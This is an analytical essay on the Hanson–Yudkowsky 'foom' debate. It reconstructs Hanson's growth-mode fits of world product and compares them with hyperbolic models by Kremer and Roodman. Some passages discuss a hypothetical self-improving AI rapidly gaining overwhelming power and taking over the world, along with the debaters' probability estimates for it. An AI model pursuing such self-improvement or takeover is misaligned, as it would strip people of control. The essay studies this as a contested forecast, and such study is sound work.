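# Growth modes versus optimization processes: two readings of past transitions and what they predict for AI

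## The 2008 debate and what the two sides disagreed about

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the artificial intelligence (AI) theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length, on the blog they then shared, about what would happen once machines could think as well as people. Both expected the world to change much faster than it does now, but they disagreed about how fast that change could be and whether a single project might come to control nearly everything. Hanson based his expectations on how quickly the human economy had grown over two million years, and Yudkowsky based his on which processes had produced designs since life began.

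Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who, according to his *Reason* magazine biography, worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley when it published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). His main concern was "Friendly AI", machines whose goals would lead them to treat people well even if nobody could overrule them.

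### Two histories

Hanson's account relies on doubling times. A quantity grows exponentially if it always takes the same time to double, and that time is its doubling time. Take an economy that produces 100 units a year and doubles every 15 years, roughly the recent pace of the world economy. It produces 200 units a year after 15 years, 400 after 30, and 102,400 after 150, which is ten doublings. If it doubled every month instead, it would reach that level in ten months.

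Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) described human history as a few very long periods of this kind of growth, which he calls growth modes. Foragers doubled their numbers about every quarter of a million years, farmers about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Fire, writing and computers all arrived within a mode and left its growth rate roughly unchanged, but a handful of other innovations moved the world from one mode to the next. In 2008 he called such a transition a "singularity" and thought another might be due within a century.

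Yudkowsky divided the past by optimization processes, meaning anything that can find a rare, good design among an enormous number of bad ones. Randomly assembling car parts will almost never produce a working car, so anything that reliably produces cars must be doing some kind of search. In his account, cumulative search began when the first self-copying molecules started natural selection. Human brains became the second such process once people could use language and writing to pass on what they had learned. The third would be an AI that could redesign itself, including the part that does the designing, which evolution and human science have so far barely changed in themselves.

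In the debate, "foom" meant the possibility that one AI system would improve itself, use the improvement to improve itself again, and go very quickly from modest to overwhelming ability. Yudkowsky credited the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had suggested that a smart mind making itself smarter could set off an "intelligence explosion".

Hanson, by contrast, thought human-level machine intelligence would most likely come from emulation, a working computer copy of a particular human brain. Engineers would scan a brain finely enough to record the place and type of every part of every neuron, model how each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the whole model on a computer. If the scans and models were good enough, the copy would respond as the original person would, even if nobody yet understood how the mind works.

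The economic consequences would come from copying. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson guessed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands or less. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for skilled workers would affect every industry at once. Hanson's argument does not require the machines to become smarter than people, or to become smarter at all. This is a large difference from Yudkowsky's picture, in which rising intelligence drives the whole change.

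### From the growth paper to the book

Hanson's position in the debate relied on numbers from a decade earlier. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a series of growth modes to estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce. He revised the paper in May 2000 and released a substantially newer version that October. He concluded that if the next transition resembled the earlier ones, the world might within a century enter a mode whose doubling time "is measured in weeks, not years".

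Hanson (2008) brought the argument to the blog on 20 June 2008 in *Outside View of Singularity*, using a distinction that Kahneman and Lovallo had drawn in 1993 in their work on forecasting. Someone who takes the inside view of a project thinks through its plan and obstacles and imagines how it will go. Someone who takes the outside view ignores most of that and looks up how similar projects, called the reference class, turned out. A team writing a textbook may expect to finish in a year, but if most textbooks take several years, several years is the better guess. Hanson complained that nearly everybody who wrote about machine intelligence took the inside view, and that errors accumulate quickly in a long chain of imagined details. He used past transitions as his reference class.

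A day later Yudkowsky answered with a mock-Platonic dialogue in *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). Plato insists that the dead must return to life because sleepers wake up. When anyone points out a difference between death and sleep, he accuses them of making excuses, like the managers of late software projects. His opponent asks why life should not be compared to a candle, which burns down and does not relight itself. Both comparisons are outside views, but they give opposite answers, and the method gives no way to choose between them. Yudkowsky was happy to use the outside view for textbooks or Christmas shopping, where people have done much the same job many times, but he denied that it works on something whose inner workings are new.

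This objection applies less strongly to Hanson than to Plato, because the farming and industrial transitions, which are both changes in the growth of one quantity, have more in common than sleep and death do. But Hanson still needed a reason to think the arrival of machine intelligence belongs in the same class, and the two sides kept returning to that question for the rest of the debate.

The two men exchanged direct replies the same month, then left the subject until the autumn. Hanson reopened it on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. A few days later he asked why anyone who doubted UberTool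 should believe that a small team of AIs, or just one, would do the same. The posts continued into December, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller.

In June 2011 the two debated in person at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky defended and Hanson opposed the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world" than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. Hanson reported in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011) that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. He did not make much of this result, and it deserves little weight because twenty fewer people voted the second time. The change in the margin could come entirely from people who dropped out or became undecided.

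The 2013 book collects the 2008 posts and adds a transcript of the live debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala, and a technical report in which Yudkowsky tried to put his case in terms closer to economics.

### What they agreed on

On 18 November 2008, before the main arguments began, Hanson published a post called "Setting the Stage", the closest thing the debate has to an agreed statement of its terms. He listed seven points on which he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed. Machine intelligence would be a development of almost unprecedented impact and risk, and was already worth thinking about. It would more likely than not arrive within a century, although progress so far did not strongly suggest that it would arrive in the next few decades. People might build it by emulating brains or by writing the program directly, using a few big insights and many small ones. Some people should be working on how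 to make it friendly. Many people said silly things about it, and it was better to ignore them than to believe the opposite.

The two remaining points are about method, and they are more surprising coming from Hanson, who was extrapolating a growth curve. The first is that mathematics and deep insights, especially from probability, can be powerful compared with fitting trends and drawing crude analogies. The second is that long-run historical trends are suggestive of the future, "but not strongly so".

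Hanson described his disagreement with Yudkowsky over routes as modest. He thought emulation would come first, in perhaps two to six decades, because direct coding had progressed slowly and most veteran AI researchers thought success there was many decades away. Yudkowsky thought direct coding would come first.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. In his comment reprinted beneath the post, Yudkowsky did not contest the figure attributed to him; he said only that Hanson was giving him too much credit for the idea.

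Hanson's figure excludes emulations, a group of AIs that rise together, and a rise that others can see coming, so it is not his probability that machine intelligence will bring rapid change. In a later interview with Hanania, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he again gave a figure below 1%, this time for an even narrower event, a fast AI takeoff that ends the world.

### Fast on both accounts

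Hanson argued against foom, but he still expected rapid change. He forecast an economy that doubles every week to every month. At one doubling a month, world output would grow about four-thousandfold in a year. In *Outside View of Singularity*, he wrote that the transition would take a few years at most. In IEEE Spectrum, he described a comparatively gentle case, in which the transition is as gradual as the Industrial Revolution on the appropriate scale. Within three years of the first clear departure from normal fluctuations, the economy would be doubling annually, and in two more years it might grow a million-fold.

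Hanson's range of "a week to a month" is somewhat faster than his stated inputs imply. He derived it in that article from the observation that earlier transitions had made growth 60 to 250 times faster, but dividing a 15-year doubling time by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. (His growth paper had used a shorter doubling time for industry and arrived at one to two and a half weeks.) He has since restated the forecast. In *Testing My Growth Model* he expected a change within five years to an economy that doubles every month or faster. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to another of his posts, quotes a looser version, with a transition of roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries, followed by doublings every few months or faster. Any of these would be the most abrupt economic change on record.

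Yudkowsky objected that no such number carries over to a self-improving AI. He wrote in June 2008 that he could well believe in a doubling time of something like seven years if the next big innovation were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. But an AI that thought millions of times faster than people, rewrote its own code and had molecular factories "would not be bound to one-month economic doubling times", so he saw no sense in predicting one month for both the drugs and the AI.

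Yudkowsky gave no doubling time for the AI. In a post also published on 18 November, he explained that his way of reasoning could support a claim like "things should speed up here", but not a claim that a particular doubling time should fall by half. He called this the weak inside view, which meant thinking about causes and drawing only loose conclusions where the support is very one-sided. This makes the two forecasts hard to compare. An economy that settled into doubling every three years would count against Hanson, but it is much less clear what growth rate would count against Yudkowsky, though he did say he would be indignant if a superintelligence made slower progress than human engineers.

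Hanson did not regard past growth as a hard limit. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of exponentials failed to continue, Hanson gave a probability of about a quarter to a half to its "not continuing roughly as it has". If every case of one AI suddenly overpowering the world would count as a break in the series, this estimate and his figure for such a takeover imply at most a 2% to 4% chance that a break would take that form. His confidence that there would be no sudden takeover therefore cannot have rested on the growth curve alone.

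It rested more on his view of who gains from a transition. Early adopters do get an advantage, he argued, but it seems to have shrunk with each transition, in part because people have become better at copying one another's discoveries. He therefore expected only moderate inequality next time, and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would not need to cooperate with a large society of equals. The Jane Street motion was about who gains, which is a separate question from how fast the economy grows. Millions of people could own an economy that doubles every month, and one company could in principle take over a slow economy.

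Hanson (2008), in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, pointed out early on that the two speed forecasts might not conflict. He was estimating the effect of the next big innovation, whatever it turned out to be, whereas Yudkowsky was estimating the effect of full artificial general intelligence, an AI with the general abilities of a human mind and full power to redesign itself. Neither had claimed that these were the same event. Hanson's unconditional estimate was meant to cover intelligence drugs, emulations and self-rewriting AI together. He accepted that some of them might bring faster growth than others, but was unsure which.

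On growth rates this is a fair reply, and it makes the order of events matter a great deal. If emulations come first, as Hanson expected, his transition happens before Yudkowsky's, and the self-improving AI arrives in an economy that is already doubling every month and full of fast, skilled competitors. If the self-improving AI comes first, the two men are predicting the speed of the same thing and cannot both be right. The reply doesn't address the other half of the dispute, which is how the gains would be divided. Hanson remarked in the same post that Yudkowsky had so far said nothing about this. When they discussed it in November, they disagreed about the probability of the same single AI, which one put at less than 1% and the other apparently at more than 10%.

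## Hanson's series: foragers, farmers and industry as growth modes

Hanson fitted a curve to 54 estimates of world product, the oldest for two million BC. He then assumed that the next transition would resemble the earlier ones, and forecast an economy that doubles every few weeks. The curve fits the estimates closely. But the estimates cannot settle which formula to use for the curve, or whether the growth of animal brains belongs in the same series as economic growth, and the forecast depends on both.

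### Estimating what foragers produced

Nobody recorded what foragers produced, so economic historians estimate it from population. For most of history, when people found a way to produce more food, their numbers rose until income per person fell back to near subsistence, the least that people can live on. Economists call such an economy Malthusian. Hanson measured world product in subsistence incomes, so four million people living at subsistence produce four million units.

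The economic historian J. Bradford DeLong had built most of the series in 1998. He inferred income per person for early dates from the rate of population growth, using a linear relation that seems to hold among poor populations. He used ordinary estimates of output for the last century or two. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* credits Hanson as the first to study output, rather than population, over such a long period.

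Hanson kept DeLong's series from 10,000 BC onward but replaced its three older figures, which came from speculations Edward Deevey published in 1960, with two population estimates. The first, suggested by genetic evidence, was about 10,000 people around two million BC. The second was half a million people at some time between one million and 500,000 BC, which Hanson entered at 750,000 BC. The population at the start of farming was about four million.

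So three population estimates determine the growth rate for nearly all of the two million years. Going from 10,000 people to four million takes about 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. The middle estimate is close to this trend, with a doubling every 220,000 years before it and every 250,000 after it. This is encouraging, but the geneticists had concluded only that they could not reject exponential growth, and with so little data they could not have rejected many other histories either. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson called the data on animals, foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". The forecasting group AI Impacts used DeLong's series in *Historical economic growth trends* and noted Hanson's complaint about the oldest figures, though its conclusions did not seem to depend on them.

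### Two curves through the same points

Hanson first modeled world product as a sum of four exponentials. Each term grows at its own constant rate, and the largest term dominates the total until a faster-growing one overtakes it. He chose the starting sizes and growth rates that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of world product, so that a 10% miss counts equally in 5000 BC and in 1950.

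| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | about 16, of brain size |
| Foragers | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | about 148 times | 8.7 |
| Farmers | 860 years | 4700 BC | about 267 times | 7.5 |
| No clear name | 58 years | 1730 | about 15 times | 3.2 |
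| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | about 4 times | over 6.3 |

The sum of exponentials had an average error of 1.8%. A hyperbolic curve's growth rate rises with its size, so it reaches infinity at a finite date. The best-fitting hyperbolic curve had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. Most of the error in the sum of exponentials came from a series of rises and falls lasting 500 to 1,500 years.

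The mode with a 58-year doubling time is awkward because it matches no familiar stage of history. Hanson thought it was there only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt, and the extra term smooths it out. Without it, the fit became visibly much worse. He therefore replaced the plain sum with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which economists use to describe how well one thing can stand in for another:

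C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

x is the old mode's contribution and y is the new one's. If a = 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. If a is very large, the result is close to the larger of x and y, so growth speeds up almost at once when y overtakes x. If a is close to zero, the changeover is very slow.

The growth rate of the total makes this easier to see. If the old mode grows at rate g and the new one at rate h, the total grows at

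(x^a · g + y^a · h) / (x^a + y^a)

This is a weighted average of the two rates. The weight on the new rate goes from 10% to 90% in about 4.4 / (a × (h − g)) years, so halving a doubles the length of the transition. With two such joins, three exponentials are enough:

| Mode | Doubling time | Overtook the old mode | Speed-up | Doublings of world product | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | about 16, of brain size | unknown |
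| Foragers | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 | unknown |
| Farmers | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times | over 9.2 | 0.094 |

For farming, a = 2.4 gives a transition of about 2,400 years, which is short compared with the 224,000 years the foraging economy took to double. For industry, a = 0.094 gives a transition of about 430 years. If the same two terms were simply added, that transition would have taken only 40 years.

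Hanson read an exponent above 1 as a sign that the new way of life replaced the old one, as when farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour. An exponent below 1 suggests that the two helped each other, as when better farming freed workers for factories and factories improved farming in return. AI Impacts also found an abrupt change in the farming era. World product doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, while every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000 years. These dates again depend on the accuracy of the underlying population estimates.

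Hanson preferred the CES curve, but the sum fits the data almost as well. Both curves have eight adjustable numbers. The CES curve's average error is 1.7%, compared with 1.8% for the sum, and its total squared error is 8.5% smaller. Low errors are also weaker evidence for a curve than they seem. A commenter under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that if a model is only a curve plus an error term, then every curve fits, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline. Choosing between curves also requires an account of how large the errors should be and how they arise.

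The 6.3-year doubling time in the second table looks odd because the world economy has never doubled that fast. It was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In a March 2000 mailing-list reply, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, he explained that the world was still in the middle of the industrial transition, where growth is only about half of what it will be at the end. The curve approaches the 6.3-year pace later. At the midpoint in 2020, it has the economy doubling every 12 or 13 years, which is faster than the world has grown since 2000.

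### From past speed-ups to a doubling time of two weeks

To forecast from either curve, Hanson treated each speed-up as a random draw from a single fixed distribution. Dividing the current doubling time by each past speed-up then gives a sample of the next doubling time.

| Past transition | CES curve, starting from 6.3 years | Sum of four, starting from 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Brains to foragers | 2.1 weeks | 0.1 years |
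| Foragers to farmers | 1.3 weeks | 0.05 years |
| Farmers to industry | 2.3 weeks | 1 year, then 4 years (two steps) |

The 6.3 years in the CES column is about 2,300 days. Dividing by 246 gives a little over nine days (1.3 weeks), and dividing by 144 gives 16 days (2.3 weeks). Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The other column gives a much wider range from the same data, from about 18 days (a twentieth of a year) to four years. The difference comes from the unnamed 58-year mode, which splits the Industrial Revolution into a roughly 15-fold step and a roughly fourfold one. If history contains steps as small as fourfold, the next step could be small too. Hanson had good reason to dislike a mode he could not interpret, but most of the narrower estimate's precision comes from his choice between two formulas that fit almost equally well.

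The estimate also depends on the starting point. If we keep the CES curve's history but start from the observed doubling time of 15 years, the farming speed-up gives a next doubling time of about three weeks and the forager one gives about five weeks. The industrial speed-up shrinks to about 60 times (909 divided by 15), which gives three months.

Hanson's published forecasts differ mainly because he combined these ingredients differently. When he first announced the idea on a mailing list, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), he gave a doubling time between one month and four years, close to what the sum of exponentials gives. In the May 2000 paper he used the CES figures and forecast a doubling time of weeks. He revised the abstract for the December 2000 version to say "days, not years", though nine to sixteen days could be described as either days or weeks. *A note on historical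 economic growth* quotes that version's conclusion as a doubling time of about two weeks or less. The December version is also more cautious. Hanson wrote that the world "could see" a dramatic change within a century, rather than "will likely see" one as in May, and the abstract describes the evidence as weakly suggestive.

Hanson's essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004) put the doubling time of the next growth mode at seven to sixteen days. The upper end is his earlier estimate of 2.3 weeks. The lower end appears to come from a transition he added at the start of the series, from the expansion of the universe to the growth of brains, in which growth sped up about 300 times.

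The 2008 range of a week to a month, given in both IEEE Spectrum and *Outside View of Singularity*, is harder to reproduce, because the stated 15-year doubling time leads to slower growth than that. Dividing the underlying 6.3-year doubling time by speed-ups of 60 to 250 gives nine days to about five weeks, which is near the published range. If Hanson did this, he mixed two ways of measuring industry, since the 60 comes from the 15-year figure and the matching speed-up for 6.3 years is 144. This possible slip changes the forecast by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the gap between two weeks and four years.

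All these forecasts concern the new mode once it is established. The transition would take only a little longer. If the next mode doubled every 2.3 weeks and joined the old one as gradually as industry joined farming, with a = 0.094 again, the weight on the new growth rate would go from 10% to 90% in about three years. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* gives an example in which the world economy grows by 6% in both 2039 and 2040. The increase in 2041 is no larger than a normal fluctuation. Growth is then 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. In an essay for *Cato Unbound*, Hanson used a looser argument that needs no curve: each past transition had taken less time than one doubling of the mode before it, so the next should take less than fifteen years.

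### Why the date is less certain than the speed

To date the next transition, Hanson assumed that modes last for a similar number of doublings. In his tables, he counts these doublings by comparing world product at the end of a mode with what the earlier modes alone would have produced by then. On this count, industry had already contributed 9.2 doublings by 2000, more than farming's 7.6 or foraging's 8.9. The industrial mode would have ended in 1976 if it had lasted for as many doublings as farming, and in 1996 if it had lasted for as many as foraging. Only the comparison with animal brains, which doubled about 16 times, put the next transition in the future, in 2072.

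He also counted how many times a mode itself doubles while it is dominant. Farming dominated from 4856 BC to 2020, about 6,900 years, which is 7.6 doublings of 909 years each. If industry also doubles 7.6 times from 2020, at 6.3 years a doubling, its period ends about 48 years later, in 2067. The forager count gives 2075 and the brain count 2120. The sum of four exponentials gives 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. Hanson's sample dates therefore cover two centuries, and three of them had passed before he published them.

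Hanson published a paper with yet another date in June 1998, the same month he announced on the mailing list that the growth series pointed to the next 50 years or so. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) asked when investment could become so profitable that growth takes off. He argued that people's preference for spending now rather than later currently holds the rate of return down. In a fast mode, only the amount of wealth available to invest would limit investment. Trends suggested that the world might enter this mode in about a century and a half.

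The later articles mostly keep the brain-based date. In 2004 Hanson expected the transition within about seven more doublings, or seventy years, because nine of the expected sixteen were already complete. In IEEE Spectrum he wrote that the transition was already overdue if one compares industry with foraging and farming, and that the comparison with brains pointed to about 2075. He added that any similarity in the number of doublings would be for an "as yet unknown reason". "Overdue" is generous to a method that gave 1976 and 1996. Those missed dates might instead suggest that modes do not last for a fixed number of doublings.

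### A test on the twentieth century

Hanson tested the curves by refitting them to data up to 1900 and using them to predict how much world product would grow by 2000. It actually grew by a factor of 37. The sum of four exponentials predicted a factor of 35, and the CES curve predicted 22. Refitting the CES curve also moved its industrial midpoint from 2020 to about 2060, but barely changed its final doubling time, from 6.3 years to 6.4. Hanson concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

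The curve he preferred therefore did much worse than the one he rejected, at least at predicting output. The agreement on 6.4 years suggests that the fit is stable, but it does not confirm that the rate is real, because nobody has yet seen an economy grow at that rate.

The test is also easier than the forecast Hanson cared about. By 1900 the industrial transition was well under way, so the curves only had to extend it, whereas forecasting the next century requires predicting a transition that has not begun. A fairer test would apply his method one step earlier, using the CES table. A forecaster in the farming era who knew only the modes up to farming would divide 909 years by 150 and by 246, and expect the next mode to double every four to six years. That is close to the fitted 6.3 years, but two and a half to four times faster than the observed 15 years. The forecaster would also expect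 farming to last 8.9 doublings, until about AD 3200, or 16 doublings, until nearly AD 10,000. The method would have predicted the speed fairly well but put the Industrial Revolution more than a thousand years too late.

### What starts a new mode

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson offered a general explanation of why growth stays steady for so long. He argued that a better part usually improves a complex machine only a little, because the machine depends on many other parts. The world economy has more parts than anything else people have made, so it should improve more smoothly. Innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, but a larger economy can explore more ideas at once, which speeds it up. From 1950 to 2003, world growth was fairly steady, and no single technology visibly affected it.

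A few changes do escape this averaging, and the May 2000 paper describes each as a new sector inside the old economy. Many activities grow faster than the economy as a whole, but nearly all of them slow down once they are limited by its size. Very rarely, one keeps its pace as it expands and reorganises the rest of the economy, which speeds up to match. If this is right, the new mode should exist on a small scale well before anyone notices it in the totals.

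Hanson looked for such an early sign of industry and found it in science. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product still took about a century to double. The number of American engineers doubled every 10 years and the number of important discoveries every 20. He suggested, "though only weakly", that the real change was in how knowledge spreads. Farming techniques spread with seeds and tools, whereas scientific knowledge spreads through networks of specialists within each subject. This would also explain why the curve's midpoint comes so late, since much of what people normally call industry would still belong to the old mode.

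The simplest explanation Hanson found for why the fast mode did not start earlier was a minimum scale. Some ways of growing are impossible until an economy is large, dense or technically advanced enough. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* applies this to the whole series. Culture may need brains of a certain size, farming may need enough foragers living close together, and industry may need enough farmers. In another version, every economy has some chance of starting a new mode, and the chance rises with its size.

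Both versions explain why a transition should come only after enough growth, but not why the thresholds should be a similar number of doublings apart or why each new mode should be 150 to 250 times faster than the last. Hanson acknowledges in the 2004 essay that economists are still "pretty ignorant" about what caused the past transitions.

To make another transition believable, Hanson looked for the part of the economy where a change could have the largest effect. The world spends only a small share of its income on land and energy, so new energy sources or space colonies would not be enough. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of manufacturing capital, which he put at less than 10% of the American economy. That left labour, which takes most of the world's income. So far machines have mostly made human workers more valuable, and slow population growth has held the economy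 back because people were still essential. If machines could do nearly every job, their number could grow as fast as the economy needed. IEEE Spectrum adds that building a machine worker takes much less time than raising and training a person, and that this difference alone could double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of computing would also keep falling, and a faster economy would put more effort into improving computers.

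Hal Finney, a programmer who reposted the 2004 essay to a mailing list, wondered how Hanson could expect machine intelligence to push the economy quickly into very fast growth. In 1998 Hanson had argued that the economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as broad as the computer, and that no single invention was likely to have this effect. The essay contains at least a partial answer, which is that computers had so far worked alongside people, while the machines Hanson had in mind would replace them.

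In the May 2000 paper, Hanson pointed to computer hardware, which had doubled every one to two years for decades, as an early sign of the next growth mode. By the logic he applied to scientific journals, the new economy should then double about every one to two years. That would still be a huge change, but roughly 25 to 50 times slower than a doubling every two weeks. He also mentioned formal models in which doubling times fall to a year or "even much less", so his argument does not depend on hardware alone. But hardware growth supports the slow end of the four-exponential forecast better than it supports his preferred forecast.

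### Brains, galaxies and the size of the sample

This series of world product has only two transitions, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. To get a third, Hanson used the fossil record. The largest animal's mass had doubled about every 70 million years since the Cambrian explosion, when animals first became common as fossils. The ratio of brain volume to the two-thirds power of body volume had doubled about every 50 million years. Adding the rates 1/50 and two thirds of 1/70 gives one doubling of the largest brain every 34 million years, or about 16 doublings since the Cambrian explosion.

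In the paper Hanson admitted that brain growth "isn't directly comparable", because it is not obviously growth in world product. He included it because an economy of people could not begin to grow until evolution had produced a land animal with hands and a brain of human size. That makes brain growth a precondition of the economy, which is a weaker claim than calling it an earlier stage of the same thing. World product is also a total, while the largest brain is an extreme case, and Hanson noted in 2004 that the typical animal had hardly changed in size.

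Leaving out brain growth changes the speed forecast surprisingly little. Its speed-up of about 150 times lies between the other two, so the CES range remains nine to sixteen days. The forecast dates depend more on it, because 2072, 2075 in *IEEE Spectrum* and the seventy years in the 2004 essay all come from the 16 doublings of brain size. Counting doublings the same way for the other modes gives only dates in the past.

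Leaving out the brain figure has a larger effect on how much confidence the pattern deserves. If speed-ups are draws from one distribution, as Hanson assumes, and their logarithms also follow a bell curve, the three CES values imply a 95% chance that the next speed-up will be between about 48 and 650 times. The new doubling time would be between three and a half days and seven weeks. With only the two economic transitions, the same calculation gives a range so wide that it includes the possibility of no speed-up at all. The two economic speed-ups could be close together by luck, and the brain figure is nearly all the evidence that they are not.

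The expansion of the universe adds less to the series. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* starts with the distance between galaxies, which should double about every ten billion years, roughly 300 times more slowly than brains. But the universe has barely completed one doubling, and its expansion is only now becoming exponential, so it breaks the rule that modes last for a similar number of doublings. It also has no clear connection to the idea of a minimum scale, since the distance between galaxies does not seem to matter to animals on Earth. Hanson later gave it little weight. *Outside View of Singularity* starts with animal brains, and IEEE Spectrum calls both the universe and brain eras very speculative, so the next transition might be the third or the fifth "depending on how you count". Yudkowsky would have chosen entirely different events.

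Hanson's main defence of using such a small sample was that there was no better one. He wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that past transitions are some of the few concrete guides to what another might be like, and that it would be foolish to ignore their patterns or to be confident that all of them will continue. In a comment under the LessWrong post *Outside view as conversation-halter*, he also objected that his replies had involved much more than projecting another jump from the last three. This is fair, as his argument about machines replacing labour doesn't depend on estimates of the population in two million BC. But that argument supports much faster growth in general, and only the series of past transitions supports a figure as exact as two weeks.

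Hanson expected even that figure only if the pattern held, and in 2008 he estimated a 25% to 50% chance that it would not.

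## Separate growth modes or one continuous acceleration

Hanson's forecast works only if growth has come in distinct modes. A rival reading of the same record is that growth has accelerated continuously, because larger populations produce more ideas and better ideas make it possible to feed more people. If so, farming and industry are bumps on a single curve, and there is no series of jumps from which to predict the size of the next one.

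### Growth that rises with size

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traces this reading to 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. They started from a peculiarity of exponential growth. If two towns each grow by 1% a year, the two together also grow by 1% a year, whether or not anyone in one town ever meets anyone in the other. But real people compete for land and copy each other's inventions, so the number of people ought to affect the growth rate. A simple equation that allows for this is

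dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

Here y is population or world product, s is a positive constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s · y^B. If B = 0, the rate never changes and growth is exponential. If B = 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Starting from a level y₀, the solution is

y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

When B is positive, the quantity in brackets shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = y₀^(−B) / (s·B), where y becomes infinite. This happens in finite time because each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. If B = 1 and the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next three take 500, 250 and 125 years, and the infinite series adds up to 2,000 years. With the same first doubling but B = 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and the total is about 3,400 years.

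Von Foerster's group calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The growth rate instead peaked at about 2.1% a year around 1970, according to *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, and has since fallen to about 1%.

The economist Michael Kremer gave the equation an economic basis in 1993. Everyone can use an invention once somebody has made it, so he assumed that technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people who might have ideas. In a Malthusian economy, population grows in step with technology, so its growth rate is also proportional to its size, which is the case B = 1. Kremer estimated B at 1.22 from data up to 1960. He also compared geographically isolated societies to see whether those that started with more people had advanced faster. An obvious difficulty is that the Industrial Revolution began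 in Britain and the Netherlands, not in China or India, which had much larger populations.

World product can accelerate even more strongly than population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) assumes that what each person produces above subsistence rises in proportion to population. The total surplus then rises with the square of population, so if population is on course to reach infinity with B = 1, the surplus reaches infinity on the same date with B = 0.5. The model's curves follow the estimates for AD 1 to 1973. The end date matters because population growth was only just beginning to slow.

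### Roodman's test of the smooth curve

Hanson's best hyperbola had an average error of 10%, against less than 2% for his own curves. This is evidence for separate modes, but his curves have eight adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier, while the equation above has only three (s, B and a starting level). A fixed curve also can't adjust to lasting shocks. If a plague kills a third of the population, the curve will miss every estimate for centuries afterwards, so a single shock is counted as many errors.

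Roodman, who was then at Open Philanthropy, built a model in which history can be knocked off course and continue from wherever it lands:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is the feedback from size to growth. The second is a steady gain or loss, such as decay. In the third, dW is a random shock at every instant and σ sets the size of the shocks. The model predicts each estimate of world product from the one before it, and Roodman chose the parameter values that made the whole sequence most likely. His preferred data run from 10,000 BC to 2019, with one figure per decade after 1950.

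He found B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In half of the futures he simulated from the 2019 economy, output reaches infinity by 2047, and the chance that it never reaches infinity is about 10^−69. When he extended the data to a million BC, the median year was 2041 or 2060, depending on whether he used one figure per decade or one per year after 1950. When he shifted the ancient estimates to allow for their large uncertainty, the date stayed between 2043 and 2050. The calculations are not recent, since a version posted in May 2026 is still dated June 2020 and uses data ending in 2019.

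The result rules out a single exponential for the whole of history, which Hanson never proposed. Roodman's checks do count against a smooth curve and in favor of separate modes. World product sits progressively higher in the model's predicted range in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and progressively lower from 1960 onwards. If the Industrial Revolution and the recent slowdown were just noise, the errors would not come in such long runs. Roodman accepted this in a comment under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. He had asked whether the apparent episodes of acceleration could be noise around a smoother trend, and within his model "the answer was no".

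The predicted date also shifts as data are added. With data up to 2000, the median year in which Roodman's model reached infinity was 2031. Adding nineteen more years of ordinary growth moved it to 2047. With DeLong's figures up to 2000, the model gave 2022.

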